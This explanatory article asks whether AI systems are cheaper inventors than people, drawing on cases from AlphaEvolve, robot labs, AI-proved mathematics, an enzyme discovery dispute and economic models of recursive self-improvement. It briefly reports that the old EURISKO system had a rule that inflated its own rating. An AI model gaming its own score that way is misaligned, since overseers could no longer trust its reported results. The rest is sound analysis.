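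The gains with the most obvious practical value were in Google's own operations. DeepMind reports that a scheduling rule written by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide. It also reports that AlphaEvolve sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini language models by 23 per cent, which shortened the training by 1 per cent. Outsiders cannot repeat these measurements, though Google had little reason to keep using code that made its data centres worse.

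In every one of these cases, people chose the problem and decided how to score the results. AlphaEvolve identified better results only by their higher scores. That is enough for sphere-packing, where the score directly measures the goal. It is less reliable where the score is a proxy for the goal, as EURISKO had shown decades earlier when one of its rules inflated its own rating.

In May 2026 Google began offering this kind of search to other scientists. Kohli and Matias, in *Gemini for Science*, announced a set of experimental tools, one of which builds on AlphaEvolve and a related system called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) describes the tool as writing and scoring thousands of variations of a program in parallel. ERA's results, published in *Nature* that week, included 40 new methods for analysing data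 from single cells that did better than the top human-made methods on a public leaderboard. But a system that tries thousands of variants against one test may end up with some that do better on that test than on new data.

### Robots that run their own experiments

For many inventions, no simulator or checker is good enough, so the machine has to run physical experiments. According to King, Jan Żytkow and colleagues built the first AI system with direct control of laboratory equipment in 1990. King's own robot scientists, Adam and Eve, took the idea much further.

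Adam studied baker's yeast. Biologists knew of chemical reactions in yeast for which they had found no gene, and Adam proposed which genes might be responsible. It had a logical model of yeast metabolism and a collection of strains that each lacked one gene. If a missing gene is responsible for a reaction, adding certain nutrients should change how that strain grows. Adam chose the strains and nutrients that would best distinguish between its competing hypotheses, ran the experiments with robotic equipment, measured the growth and revised the probability of each hypothesis.

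In 2009 King's team reported that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and found support for 12 of them. The researchers checked some of its conclusions by hand. King considers Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own through such cycles. The cycles were automatic, but his team had chosen the subject, written the model and designed the growth test. Adam's findings were discoveries about yeast, not inventions.

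Eve came closer to inventing, since it looked for drugs. It tested part of a library of compounds, retested the promising ones and learned which chemical features were associated with success. It then used those findings to choose the next compounds, so it didn't have to test the whole library. In work published in 2018, Eve helped show that triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient once common in toothpaste, blocks an enzyme that malaria parasites need. That made triclosan a candidate for further work, but it was still a long way from being a medicine. King considers Eve the origin of today's self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses each experiment based on the results of the last.

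In 2023, researchers at Berkeley, working with Google DeepMind, reported that a robotic laboratory had made 36 of the 57 materials they had asked for. The system identified its products from X-ray patterns. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists examined the published patterns and argued that the automatic analysis had misread many of them and that the laboratory had made no new materials. If they are right, the system recorded errors as successes, and it took outside chemists to find them.

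By 2026 language models could also help to choose what to investigate. Molecule.one, a Polish start-up, has built a robotic chemistry laboratory and a platform called Maria to direct it. In June OpenAI described connecting its model GPT-5.4 to Maria and asking for an improvement to any one of several important types of reaction. The most promising proposal concerned Chan–Lam coupling, which joins carbon to nitrogen. According to Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, quoted in R&D World, the company's scientists wrote the prompts, while GPT-5.4 proposed both the reaction and the idea that a mild oxidant would raise the yield.

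The robots' experiments supported that idea. Chemists then repeated a sample of the reactions by hand, which would expose an effect that came from the robots or the tiny volumes they handle. Yields rose for 11 of 14 pairs of ingredients and more than doubled for eight. People had chosen which of the model's proposals to test and made limited corrections to its plans.

### A month in the Molecule.one laboratory

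In a more ambitious project that autumn, Google DeepMind and Molecule.one set out to test whether an AI system could come up with a research idea that chemists would find worthwhile, and then carry it out. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* presents the result as a new chemical process that Google's model Gemini 4 and Maria "conceived and validated" in 31 days. The fullest account of those days is *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家 that relays a TechCrunch report.

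The project began on 2 October. The researchers gave the system a little direction, as a supervisor might give a graduate student. For example, they suggested that it look for valuable reagents that could make new reactions possible. They also asked for a "one-pot" method, in which every step takes place in the same vessel, because that keeps costs down.

Within three days the system had a detailed plan. The plan was to join amines and aldehydes, two common kinds of ingredient, through a nitrogen atom and then remove the nitrogen, leaving the two pieces bonded carbon to carbon. Many drugs contain structures of this sort. Chemists call such precise changes to a molecule's framework skeletal editing, and the researchers described removing a single atom in this way as a holy grail of organic chemistry.

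On 12 October Maria planned 384 experiments in half an hour, and chemists adjusted the plan. The robots started work two days later. The results suggested that the first stage of the reaction had gone well, but the nitrogen was still there. Chemists ran further tests on the products and found the cause, which neither the people nor the AI had noticed beforehand. Two ingredients used in nearly all 384 experiments reacted badly with each other.

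One of the planned experiments had worked without the problematic pair. After some checks of their own, the chemists asked Gemini and Maria to plan another round with the problematic ingredient replaced and other conditions changed. In that round, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In a final set of seven one-pot reactions, six gave the intended product. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that by 1 November the team had established that the reaction worked with a broad range of starting compounds.

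Inc. Russia puts the total at 52 different compounds, 39 of which have no exact match in two large commercial catalogues, and says the method uses a reagent that costs less than a tenth as much as the specialised alternative. Absence from two catalogues is a fairly weak kind of novelty, because nobody yet knows whether any of the 52 compounds is useful. The method is more important. It is new and worked repeatedly in the laboratory, so it has a good claim to be an invention, although nobody has tested it at industrial scale.

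It is harder to say how much of the invention was the machine's. People set the general direction, and the AI chose the specific problem within it, which is more than Adam or AlphaEvolve did. The test was clear, because the reaction either removed the nitrogen or it didn't. But when the test went badly, chemists found out why. The system might have worked this out from the single success, given another month and more experiments. A second run without the chemists' diagnosis could test that. The companies' preprint uses "near autonomous" in its title, where "near" allows for the chemists' diagnosis, the step on which the project depended.

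The researchers report that the AI also misread some of the papers it cited, and they are not ready to leave all the work to it. They expect more computing power to fix some of these faults. Such a system is appealing because it could run thousands of these projects at once, but someone would then have to diagnose thousands of failed first rounds.

### Mathematics faster than people can read it

The most striking claim of 2026 came from mathematics, where the test can be almost entirely automatic. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an unreleased system had solved one of the best-known problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had not established whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. The system's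 proof concludes that the speed can grow without limit. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for an answer either way.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* describes how the company did it. OpenAI first assigned about 100 AI agents to the related Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction, and they had a result after some 50 hours. It then assigned roughly 10,000 agents to Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, and they exchanged 2.7 million messages in that time. Another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a computer language for mathematics.

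Lean's checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it rejects a fluent but faulty argument. It does not check whether the statement in Lean matches the problem the Clay Institute set. People have to compare the two, which is much less work than checking the proof.

When OpenAI announced the result, nobody outside the company had verified it, and the Clay Institute had not accepted it. Two weeks later, mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research. He thinks the proof could help the field after serious rewriting.

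A proof about fluids is a discovery, and any inventions would have to come from how people used it. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, told NPR that a deeper understanding of the equations could lead to better models of turbulence and of lift in aircraft. So far the proof has provided an answer but little of that understanding. Perhaps a machine could use a proof that people find unreadable, but nobody has demonstrated this.

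The work's origins are also disputed. OpenAI started on 1 September, after hearing rumours that Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at the rival company Anthropic, had solved a related problem. That problem turned out to concern the Euler equations with an outside force, and OpenAI acknowledged that the two men had solved it first. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that rumours about the proof's origin circulated among mathematicians before the announcement, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

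Even if there was no wrongdoing, human mathematicians did more than supply the problem. They had been closing in on a solution for years, and OpenAI used news of their progress to decide where to send its agents. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI in its headline and "mathematicians at OpenAI" in the summary underneath. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a statement on 11 September that criticised the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI then set up an independent group of mathematicians to help review and publish new results, but gave it no say over how fast the company pursues them.

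Such a group soon had plenty to review. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, and the company warned that the others could contain errors. A mathematician who checked one manuscript a week would need about fourteen years to finish. The figure of 722 measures only how much the model wrote. It will take much longer to establish how many of the results are correct, new and interesting, and there is no automatic way to check whether a result is interesting.

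### Anthropic's enzyme system

On 23 September, Anthropic announced that its language model Claude had found a previously undescribed biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. The finding involves reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* says biologists at the company asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of these enzymes. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picking out 3,500 of the enzymes and then narrowing them to the 20 most compelling. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme.

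The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the new system might be another way to edit genes, and shares in gene-editing companies fell. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, but claimed to be the first to recognise the repeating pattern alongside it. The company named the combination ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

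Anthropic's scientists have run laboratory experiments on ART, but nobody has shown what it does, and the work had not been peer reviewed when the dispute began. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but preliminary and pointed out that they do not demonstrate gene editing. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, found the work "genuinely intriguing". So far, ART is a possible discovery, and it would lead to an invention only if somebody made it do something useful.

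Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that they had shared key results with Claude while using it regularly for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre says that his group recognised the pattern more than a year before Anthropic did. He worries that Anthropic trained later versions of Claude on the group's material, and that this might have guided them towards the answer.

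Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations. Nobody has produced evidence to the contrary. If Mestre's dates are right, his group found the pattern first, but Claude may still have found it independently, as has happened with many pairs of human scientists.

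Anthropic could help settle the matter by publishing the exact prompts, which its report left out, and the agents' records of their work. Repeating the search with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen group wrote about the pattern would give stronger evidence. If that model found ART, it would show that Claude did not need the group's work to find it, but a failure would prove little because an older model might simply be worse at biology.

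## When is a machine the cheaper inventor?

Let g be the cost of producing a candidate, t the cost of testing it and p the share of candidates that work. The average cost C of one working invention is then

C = (g + t) / p

If one candidate in ten works, an inventor must pay to produce and test ten candidates, on average, to get one that works.

Suppose a person spends $5,000 worth of time on each candidate, and one in ten works. A machine produces candidates for $5 each, but only one in a thousand works. In this invented example, which inventor is cheaper depends on the price of testing each candidate.

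| Cost of one test | Person's cost per working invention | Machine's cost per working invention |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $50,010 | $6,000 |
| $45 | $50,450 | $50,000 |
| $1,000 | $60,000 | $1,005,000 |

As the price of a test rises, the person's cost barely changes, because most of it is for thinking. The machine needs a thousand tests, so its cost rises a hundred times as fast. The two costs are equal when a test costs a little over $45, and the machine is the cheaper inventor only below that price.

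Making the machine's ideas even cheaper hardly helps. If they cost nothing, the break-even point would rise only to about $50. If one in a hundred of the machine's ideas worked instead of one in a thousand, it would rise to $550. If they worked as often as the person's, the machine would be cheaper whatever a test cost.

### From proofs to medicines

By this reasoning, machines should do best in mathematics, at least where a program such as Lean can check a proof at almost no cost. Much of software development is similar, because running a program usually takes seconds. But a program can pass every automated test and still be useless to customers, and finding that out takes longer and costs more.

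Chemistry is somewhere in the middle. A reaction uses up ingredients and equipment time, although a robot can run hundreds in a batch, as Molecule.one's did. Medicine is the hardest case because a clinical trial can cost millions of dollars. At $1 million a test, the machine in the example would spend about $1 billion on each working drug, while the person would spend about $10 million.

Before running clinical trials, drug companies test compounds in a dish and then in animals, and only those that pass reach patients. A machine may therefore be the cheaper way to find compounds that work in a dish without being a cheaper way to get a medicine.

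The formula leaves out how much an invention is worth, so a slightly faster sorting program and a new antibiotic count as one invention each. It also leaves out time, although a machine that can run a thousand tests at once may be worth its higher cost in an epidemic. It excludes the cost of training the machine or building its laboratory, which the owner has to spread over everything the machine invents. It also excludes the work of choosing the problem.

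### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

People rarely publish the figures that the formula needs, because they announce successes but not failures. One exception is *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. The problems in it come from the hundreds that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues them, picked 68 that he considered both important and difficult. All were unsolved in August 2026.

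Epoch gave five language models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours. A model had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, without help from people. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247. The other four solved none.

Each solution cost much more than $247 if we include the 66 failed attempts. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) puts the expected cost at roughly $10,000, which is $300 divided by a success rate of 3 per cent. The real spending was higher, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and Epoch's software metered it at an older model's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Each failed attempt actually cost about $550. With that budget, Astra also solved a third problem for $405, which the official score leaves out. If we count all the spending and all three solutions, each solution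 cost a little over $12,000.

Epoch then retried the same problems with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, including the first run, Astra solved five problems and used more than $220,000 of computing, or about $44,000 per problem solved. This average overstates what a sensible buyer would pay, because some of the money went on solving the same problems again. The repeated attempts also show that success varied widely between problems, which an average success rate would not show. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, once for only $47, and another in all four, while all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the unsolved problems failed.

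So p was close to 1 for a couple of the problems and apparently close to 0 for most, rather than 3 per cent for each. If a model can't solve a problem, running it again just costs another few hundred dollars. Larger budgets did help with some problems, though. Two of the five problems were solved in only one attempt out of three, and both of those solutions cost more than $300.

The proofs were easy to check, but writing them in a form that Lean can check took a lot of work. A mathematician can cite a known theorem in one line, whereas a Lean proof may have to prove that theorem from scratch if nobody has added it to the library. When an OpenAI model disproved a different Erdős conjecture earlier in the year, its argument was 18 pages long, and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines of code. In the formula, Lean lowers t and raises g. The alternative is to have experts judge the proofs.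 Adamczewski and Bloom describe another project, First Proof, in which thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each.

At $150 an hour, $10,000 buys about 67 hours of a researcher's time. Few people would expect a mathematician to solve one of these problems in 67 hours, since one of the five that Astra solved dates from 1931. For those five, the machine was almost certainly cheaper. But the choice of problems was unfair to people, because Bloom included only problems that people had so far failed to solve, which excluded any Erdős problem that a mathematician had solved in a weekend. The results were also discoveries rather than inventions. And the test only measured solving problems, while Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often the harder part of research.

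The count has risen quickly since. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks solutions from any source, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 manuscripts that month. To work out what those solutions cost, we would need to know how many problems OpenAI's system attempted and how much computing it used, including on failed attempts.

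### The low-hanging fruit

A contest called the NanoGPT speedrun allows a more direct comparison with people. Contestants look for ways to train a small language model to a fixed standard in less time on the same equipment. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Their improvements are inventions, though mostly small ones.

METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, estimated the cost of such improvements for people and for AI agents. It interviewed two of the most prolific contestants and had a language model estimate the work behind the other entries. It concluded that people needed around 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1 per cent improvement. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. One contestant described tinkering for about 20 hours before setting a single record.

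METR then ran six AI models as agents and let them spend up to $10,000 each. It calculated each one's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The horizon was zero for the two oldest models, whose apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had a horizon of $3,300 and made training about 1.5 per cent faster.

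Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its set-up encouraged waste by giving the agents constant access to 32 powerful chips. But it thinks cheaper experiments would not have changed the horizon much, because the agents were running out of good ideas.

The dollar figures are shaky. If a 1 per cent improvement costs people $1,000, Claude's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR also tested people and agents only separately, so we don't know whether a team of both would have been cheaper than either.

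An agent that beats a person with the first $1,000 may not do so with the next $1,000. To explain why, Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. It quickly picks everything within its reach, and after that it is not much use until somebody builds a taller one. In the formula, p starts high and then falls towards zero. People also run out of easy ideas, but in METR's data they were still finding improvements at about the same cost after more than a year.

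### Do ideas get harder to find?

If the easy ideas go first, inventing should become more expensive for everyone. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues looked for this in a range of industries, products and firms. They measured research productivity, which is a field's rate of progress divided by its research effort.

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip. The doublings continued for decades, but each now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen to less than an eighteenth of what it was. The paper reports rising effort and falling productivity in every area it covers.

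The result depends on treating every doubling as the same amount of progress. Doubling two thousand transistors adds two thousand, while doubling two billion adds two billion, and a researcher today adds far more transistors than one in 1971 did. Economists reasonably prefer to count doublings because economic growth is also a percentage, but this does not show that researchers have become worse at having ideas.

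Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the finding. Using four decades of data on firms, they report that patents per unit of research spending have gone up. Firms that patent more still become more productive, and that link has stayed fairly steady. The growth that remains after allowing for patents has fallen. These results make Bloom and colleagues' explanation less certain, but they don't refute it, because patents are a poor count of inventions.

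The disagreement matters for what machines could achieve. As the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out, if the problem is that each researcher achieves less, the obvious remedy is more researchers, and AI could supply them in enormous numbers. If ideas are still plentiful but hard to turn into growth, more ideas would help much less.

We can't tell from either view whether a person or a machine is cheaper. Suppose ideas become twice as hard to find, so that one in twenty of the person's candidates works and one in two thousand of the machine's. Both costs double, and the break-even point stays at $45. It moves only if the difficulty rises by a larger factor for one than for the other. The apple-picking model suggests it may rise more for the machine.

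### The slowest step

Even a machine that proposes excellent candidates may not speed up invention very much. In another invented example, a project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on finding and planning candidates and 20 on testing them. If a machine does the first part a hundred times faster, that part takes 0.8 days and the project takes 20.8, so the whole project is less than five times faster. A machine that did the first part instantly would save only another 0.8 days.

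Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply the same idea to the whole economy. They draw on the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that sectors in which productivity rises quickly tend to shrink as a share of the economy, and give farming as an example. Slow-improving sectors, perhaps including many services, take up a growing share, so how fast the economy can grow may depend, in the chapter's words, on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Similarly, testing's share of the time in the 100-day project rose from a fifth to 96 per cent.

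Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, calls such steps "weak links". He notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. He still thinks it quite possible that automating intelligence will make the economy grow faster, though weak links would slow the acceleration.

The argument depends on the slow step being essential, and sometimes an invention makes it unnecessary. Biologists once had to work out a protein's shape in the laboratory, but for many purposes they can now look up AlphaFold's prediction. A cheap substitute can also replace many expensive tests without replacing all of them. NASA's simulator spared its engineers from building every candidate antenna, although they still had to measure the winning design.

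### Cheaper tests, and fewer of them

Self-driving laboratories can reduce the cost of each test. Suppose a robot cuts it from $1,000 to $40 in the invented example. A working invention then costs $45,000 with the machine and $50,400 with a person who uses the same robot. The machine is now slightly cheaper, whereas at $1,000 per test it was far too expensive to compete.

A small added expense per test can erase that lead. If a technician has to spend ten minutes on each result, at $60 an hour, the test costs $50 instead of $40. The machine's total rises to $55,000 and the person's to only $50,500, because the machine tests a thousand candidates and the person tests ten. The cost of testing should also include the time that Molecule.one's chemists spent diagnosing their failed first round.

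Robots also do little to speed up tests that are slow for reasons other than labour. For example, however quickly a laboratory adds yeast to a plate, it still has to wait for the yeast to grow.

The other approach is to predict which candidates will fail and not test them. Good prediction helps machines much more than people. Suppose a program can examine each of the machine's thousand candidates for $1, and it discards 980 while keeping the one that works. Producing and examining the candidates costs $6,000, and testing the remaining 20 at $1,000 each costs $20,000, for a total of $26,000. The person was paying $60,000 and could save at most about $9,000 by using the same program, because most of the person's cost is in having the ideas.

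The machine's cost advantage depends on how accurate the program's predictions are. If the program rejects two of every three working candidates, the machine's cost triples to $78,000 and the person is cheaper again. Such programs learn from past results, so they are least reliable on candidates unlike any they learned from, and those candidates may be the most valuable. A wide search also tends to find candidates that the program scores too highly, much as EURISKO's did.

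A person can also do the filtering. If a chemist spends $20 worth of time on each of the thousand candidates and chooses as well as the program did, the total is $45,000, which is less than either the person or the machine would have spent alone. In this way, a mixed team could remain the cheapest inventor for a while, until a program could choose as well as the chemist for a dollar per candidate.

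### Machines that improve machines

A machine that can invent might also invent better machines. If AI agents found better ways to build language models, the next models might find better ways still. Each round could lower the cost of candidates and raise the success rate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine when this loop could reach "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it keeps accelerating without any more people or computing power.

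Replacing every human researcher with a machine would not guarantee that improvements compound. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and the better machine does not make up for the added difficulty, progress still slows. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to an epidemic. An infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case, and improvements compound if the feedback from better machines outweighs the growing difficulty of research. According to the paper, very fast progress can occur without crossing this threshold, and a system can cross it before anybody notices an acceleration.

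Cunningham and colleagues estimate where the threshold lies by multiplying three quantities, whose product has to exceed 1:

- **The return to research.** This is the growth in algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability, divided by the growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on ability.** They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their estimate is 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points.
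- **The effect of ability on research.** This is the proportion by which one more point on the index raises research effort, and almost no direct evidence exists for it.

Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. A rough estimate of the actual figure comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from around the start of that period had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, engineers at Anthropic who answered a survey thought Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the 15 per cent threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

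Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gains, which would put the true figure below 9 per cent. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and the most recent points have probably added more than the early ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for coding by its own models had grown a hundredfold in six months, which would be unlikely if the models were not helping.

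The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate that it grows tenfold. If the tenfold estimate is right and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, given how much work companies are handing to AI, which would raise the threshold. Two of these researchers, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is rather weak evidence about whether the loop has started, though it is good evidence about which numbers matter.

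Bottlenecks could also stop a loop that has already started. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing at all, the total would fall by only half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", because progress is fast until the other process accounts for nearly all of the computing. They expect AI to help most where improvements are cheap to check, as in making a finished model run faster. A new design for the model itself is much more expensive to check. According to METR, developers of a new training method may have to spend millions of dollars on computing before they learn how well it works on the largest models.

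The loop therefore follows the same formula as any other kind of invention. If it did take off, Cunningham and colleagues would expect the first gains in work that a computer can check by itself, such as software and mathematics, and perhaps in computational chemistry. Messier fields could lag far behind. In medicine, a better machine could save many trials by proposing drugs that fail less often, but measuring five-year survival would still take five years.

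## How do machines and people compare on the same inventive work?

Few people publish what they spent on an invention, so researchers usually compare machines and people by giving them similar work and having someone judge the results. The work is nearly always research that needs only a computer, and much of it is about AI itself. A project may produce a discovery, such as a fact about how language models behave, or an invention, such as a better way to train them. Researchers rarely separate the two in these comparisons, so the results are only a rough guide to inventing.

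### Ideas before and after somebody tries them

New Atlas' *AIs generate more novel and exciting research ideas than human experts* describes a 2024 study in which Chenglei Si and colleagues compared research ideas from experts with ideas from a language model. The team paid 49 specialists in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, to write ideas on seven topics. Each idea earned $300, and the best five earned a bonus. A language model wrote ideas on the same topics. Another program rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing whether a person or the model had written them.

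The reviewers rated the model's ideas clearly higher than people's for novelty and excitement. They rated them slightly lower for feasibility and slightly higher for likely effectiveness, but both of these differences could be due to chance. The model also repeated itself, even after the researchers told it not to, and judged ideas poorly.

The main weakness is that nobody had yet tried any of the ideas. An idea can look new because it is original, or because everyone who thought of it earlier saw why it would fail. Si and colleagues reported in 2025 on what happened when researchers carried out the ideas. The model's advantage disappeared, according to *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026). None of the 2026 studies described below repeats this pair of experiments with newer models, so the result may no longer hold.

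A much larger study of ideas appeared in June 2026, but it addressed a different question. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, started from 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A program extracted each preprint's puzzle and background but left out the authors' own hypotheses. Twenty-six language models then proposed hypotheses, and the preprint's author rated five of the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and the author's own willingness to adopt them. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

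Average ratings were near the middle of the scale in every field, and lowest in social science. Scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, which they considered more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. When deciding what to adopt, they also gave more weight to an idea's probability of being true than to its novelty. If scientists generally choose projects this way, a lead in novelty like the one Si's team found in 2024 matters less than it seems to.

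The scientists did not rate any human ideas, so we can't tell whether a colleague's suggestions would have scored better than middling. An author who prefers familiar ideas may also mark down a good one that goes in another direction. The models the paper names, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026.

Bao and colleagues compared models with people in one respect, the number of null hypotheses each proposed. A null hypothesis is a claim that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. People proposed few of them, and every model proposed fewer still, including two systems that could search the web. This is probably because scientists seldom publish failures, so training data contains few examples. It is a handicap for an inventor, who can rule out an idea already known to fail without having to test it.

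### When a program keeps the score

Programs can score some work without a panel of judges. RE-Bench, for example, gives agents and human experts seven machine-learning engineering problems to attempt under time limits. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, report that agents from 2024 and 2025 beat experts under short time limits but lost to them under long ones. A plausible explanation is that agents make their first few attempts very quickly, while people learn more from failed attempts. METR's speedrun test showed the same pattern with newer models, although it limited spending rather than time.

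Agents have since passed human results on several tasks of this type. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists three examples from 2026. In one, agents run by the company Prime Intellect searched for faster ways to train the small model used in the speedrun. In another, agents looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. In the third, agents tried to improve the tools and instructions of an automated research system. In each case the agents had a fixed metric to improve, so they could make a change, check the result and try again.

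A more impressive case comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, holds that certain points of a function, called its nontrivial zeros, all lie on one line. By 2020 mathematicians had proved that at least about 42 per cent of them do. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the proven share to more than 66 per cent. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, a member of staff with no mathematical training had asked the model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to it. The model generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about 60 other agents.

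Mathematicians then condensed the argument and looked for gaps, and a formal version passed checking in Lean. Someone later proved the same bounds by a different method. The model and the mathematicians worked on the same problem under the same standard of proof, so the comparison is fair. But it is a single success reported by the company that sells the model, and nobody outside the company knows how many other attempts failed. The result is also a discovery about numbers that has not led to an invention so far.

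### Research questions without a score

Most research questions have no numerical score to improve, so a common way to test machines on them is to submit machine-written papers to a conference. In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. People had picked the most promising outputs to submit.

Peer review is an unreliable standard. Kirgis and colleagues note that the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, have twice sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. A company can also submit many machine-written papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

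Researchers ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They found good unpublished papers, gave an agent the central research question of each, and asked the original authors to grade what the agent wrote. The agent couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

The test covered questions from two papers. One was about the personas, or characters, that language models adopt, and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect a change in the nature of the data given to a certain kind of model, which calls for an invention because a working detector would be a new method. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and an additional budget for experiments.

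Both papers failed, with the persona paper scoring 2 and the detector paper 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. But the agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults in their computing set-up and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents went wrong in deciding what to do. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents began with their most ambitious idea, tested it on a little data and dropped it when it failed, which left them with their weakest ideas at the end. In the detector project, the agent tested a few signals and then concluded that no usable signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

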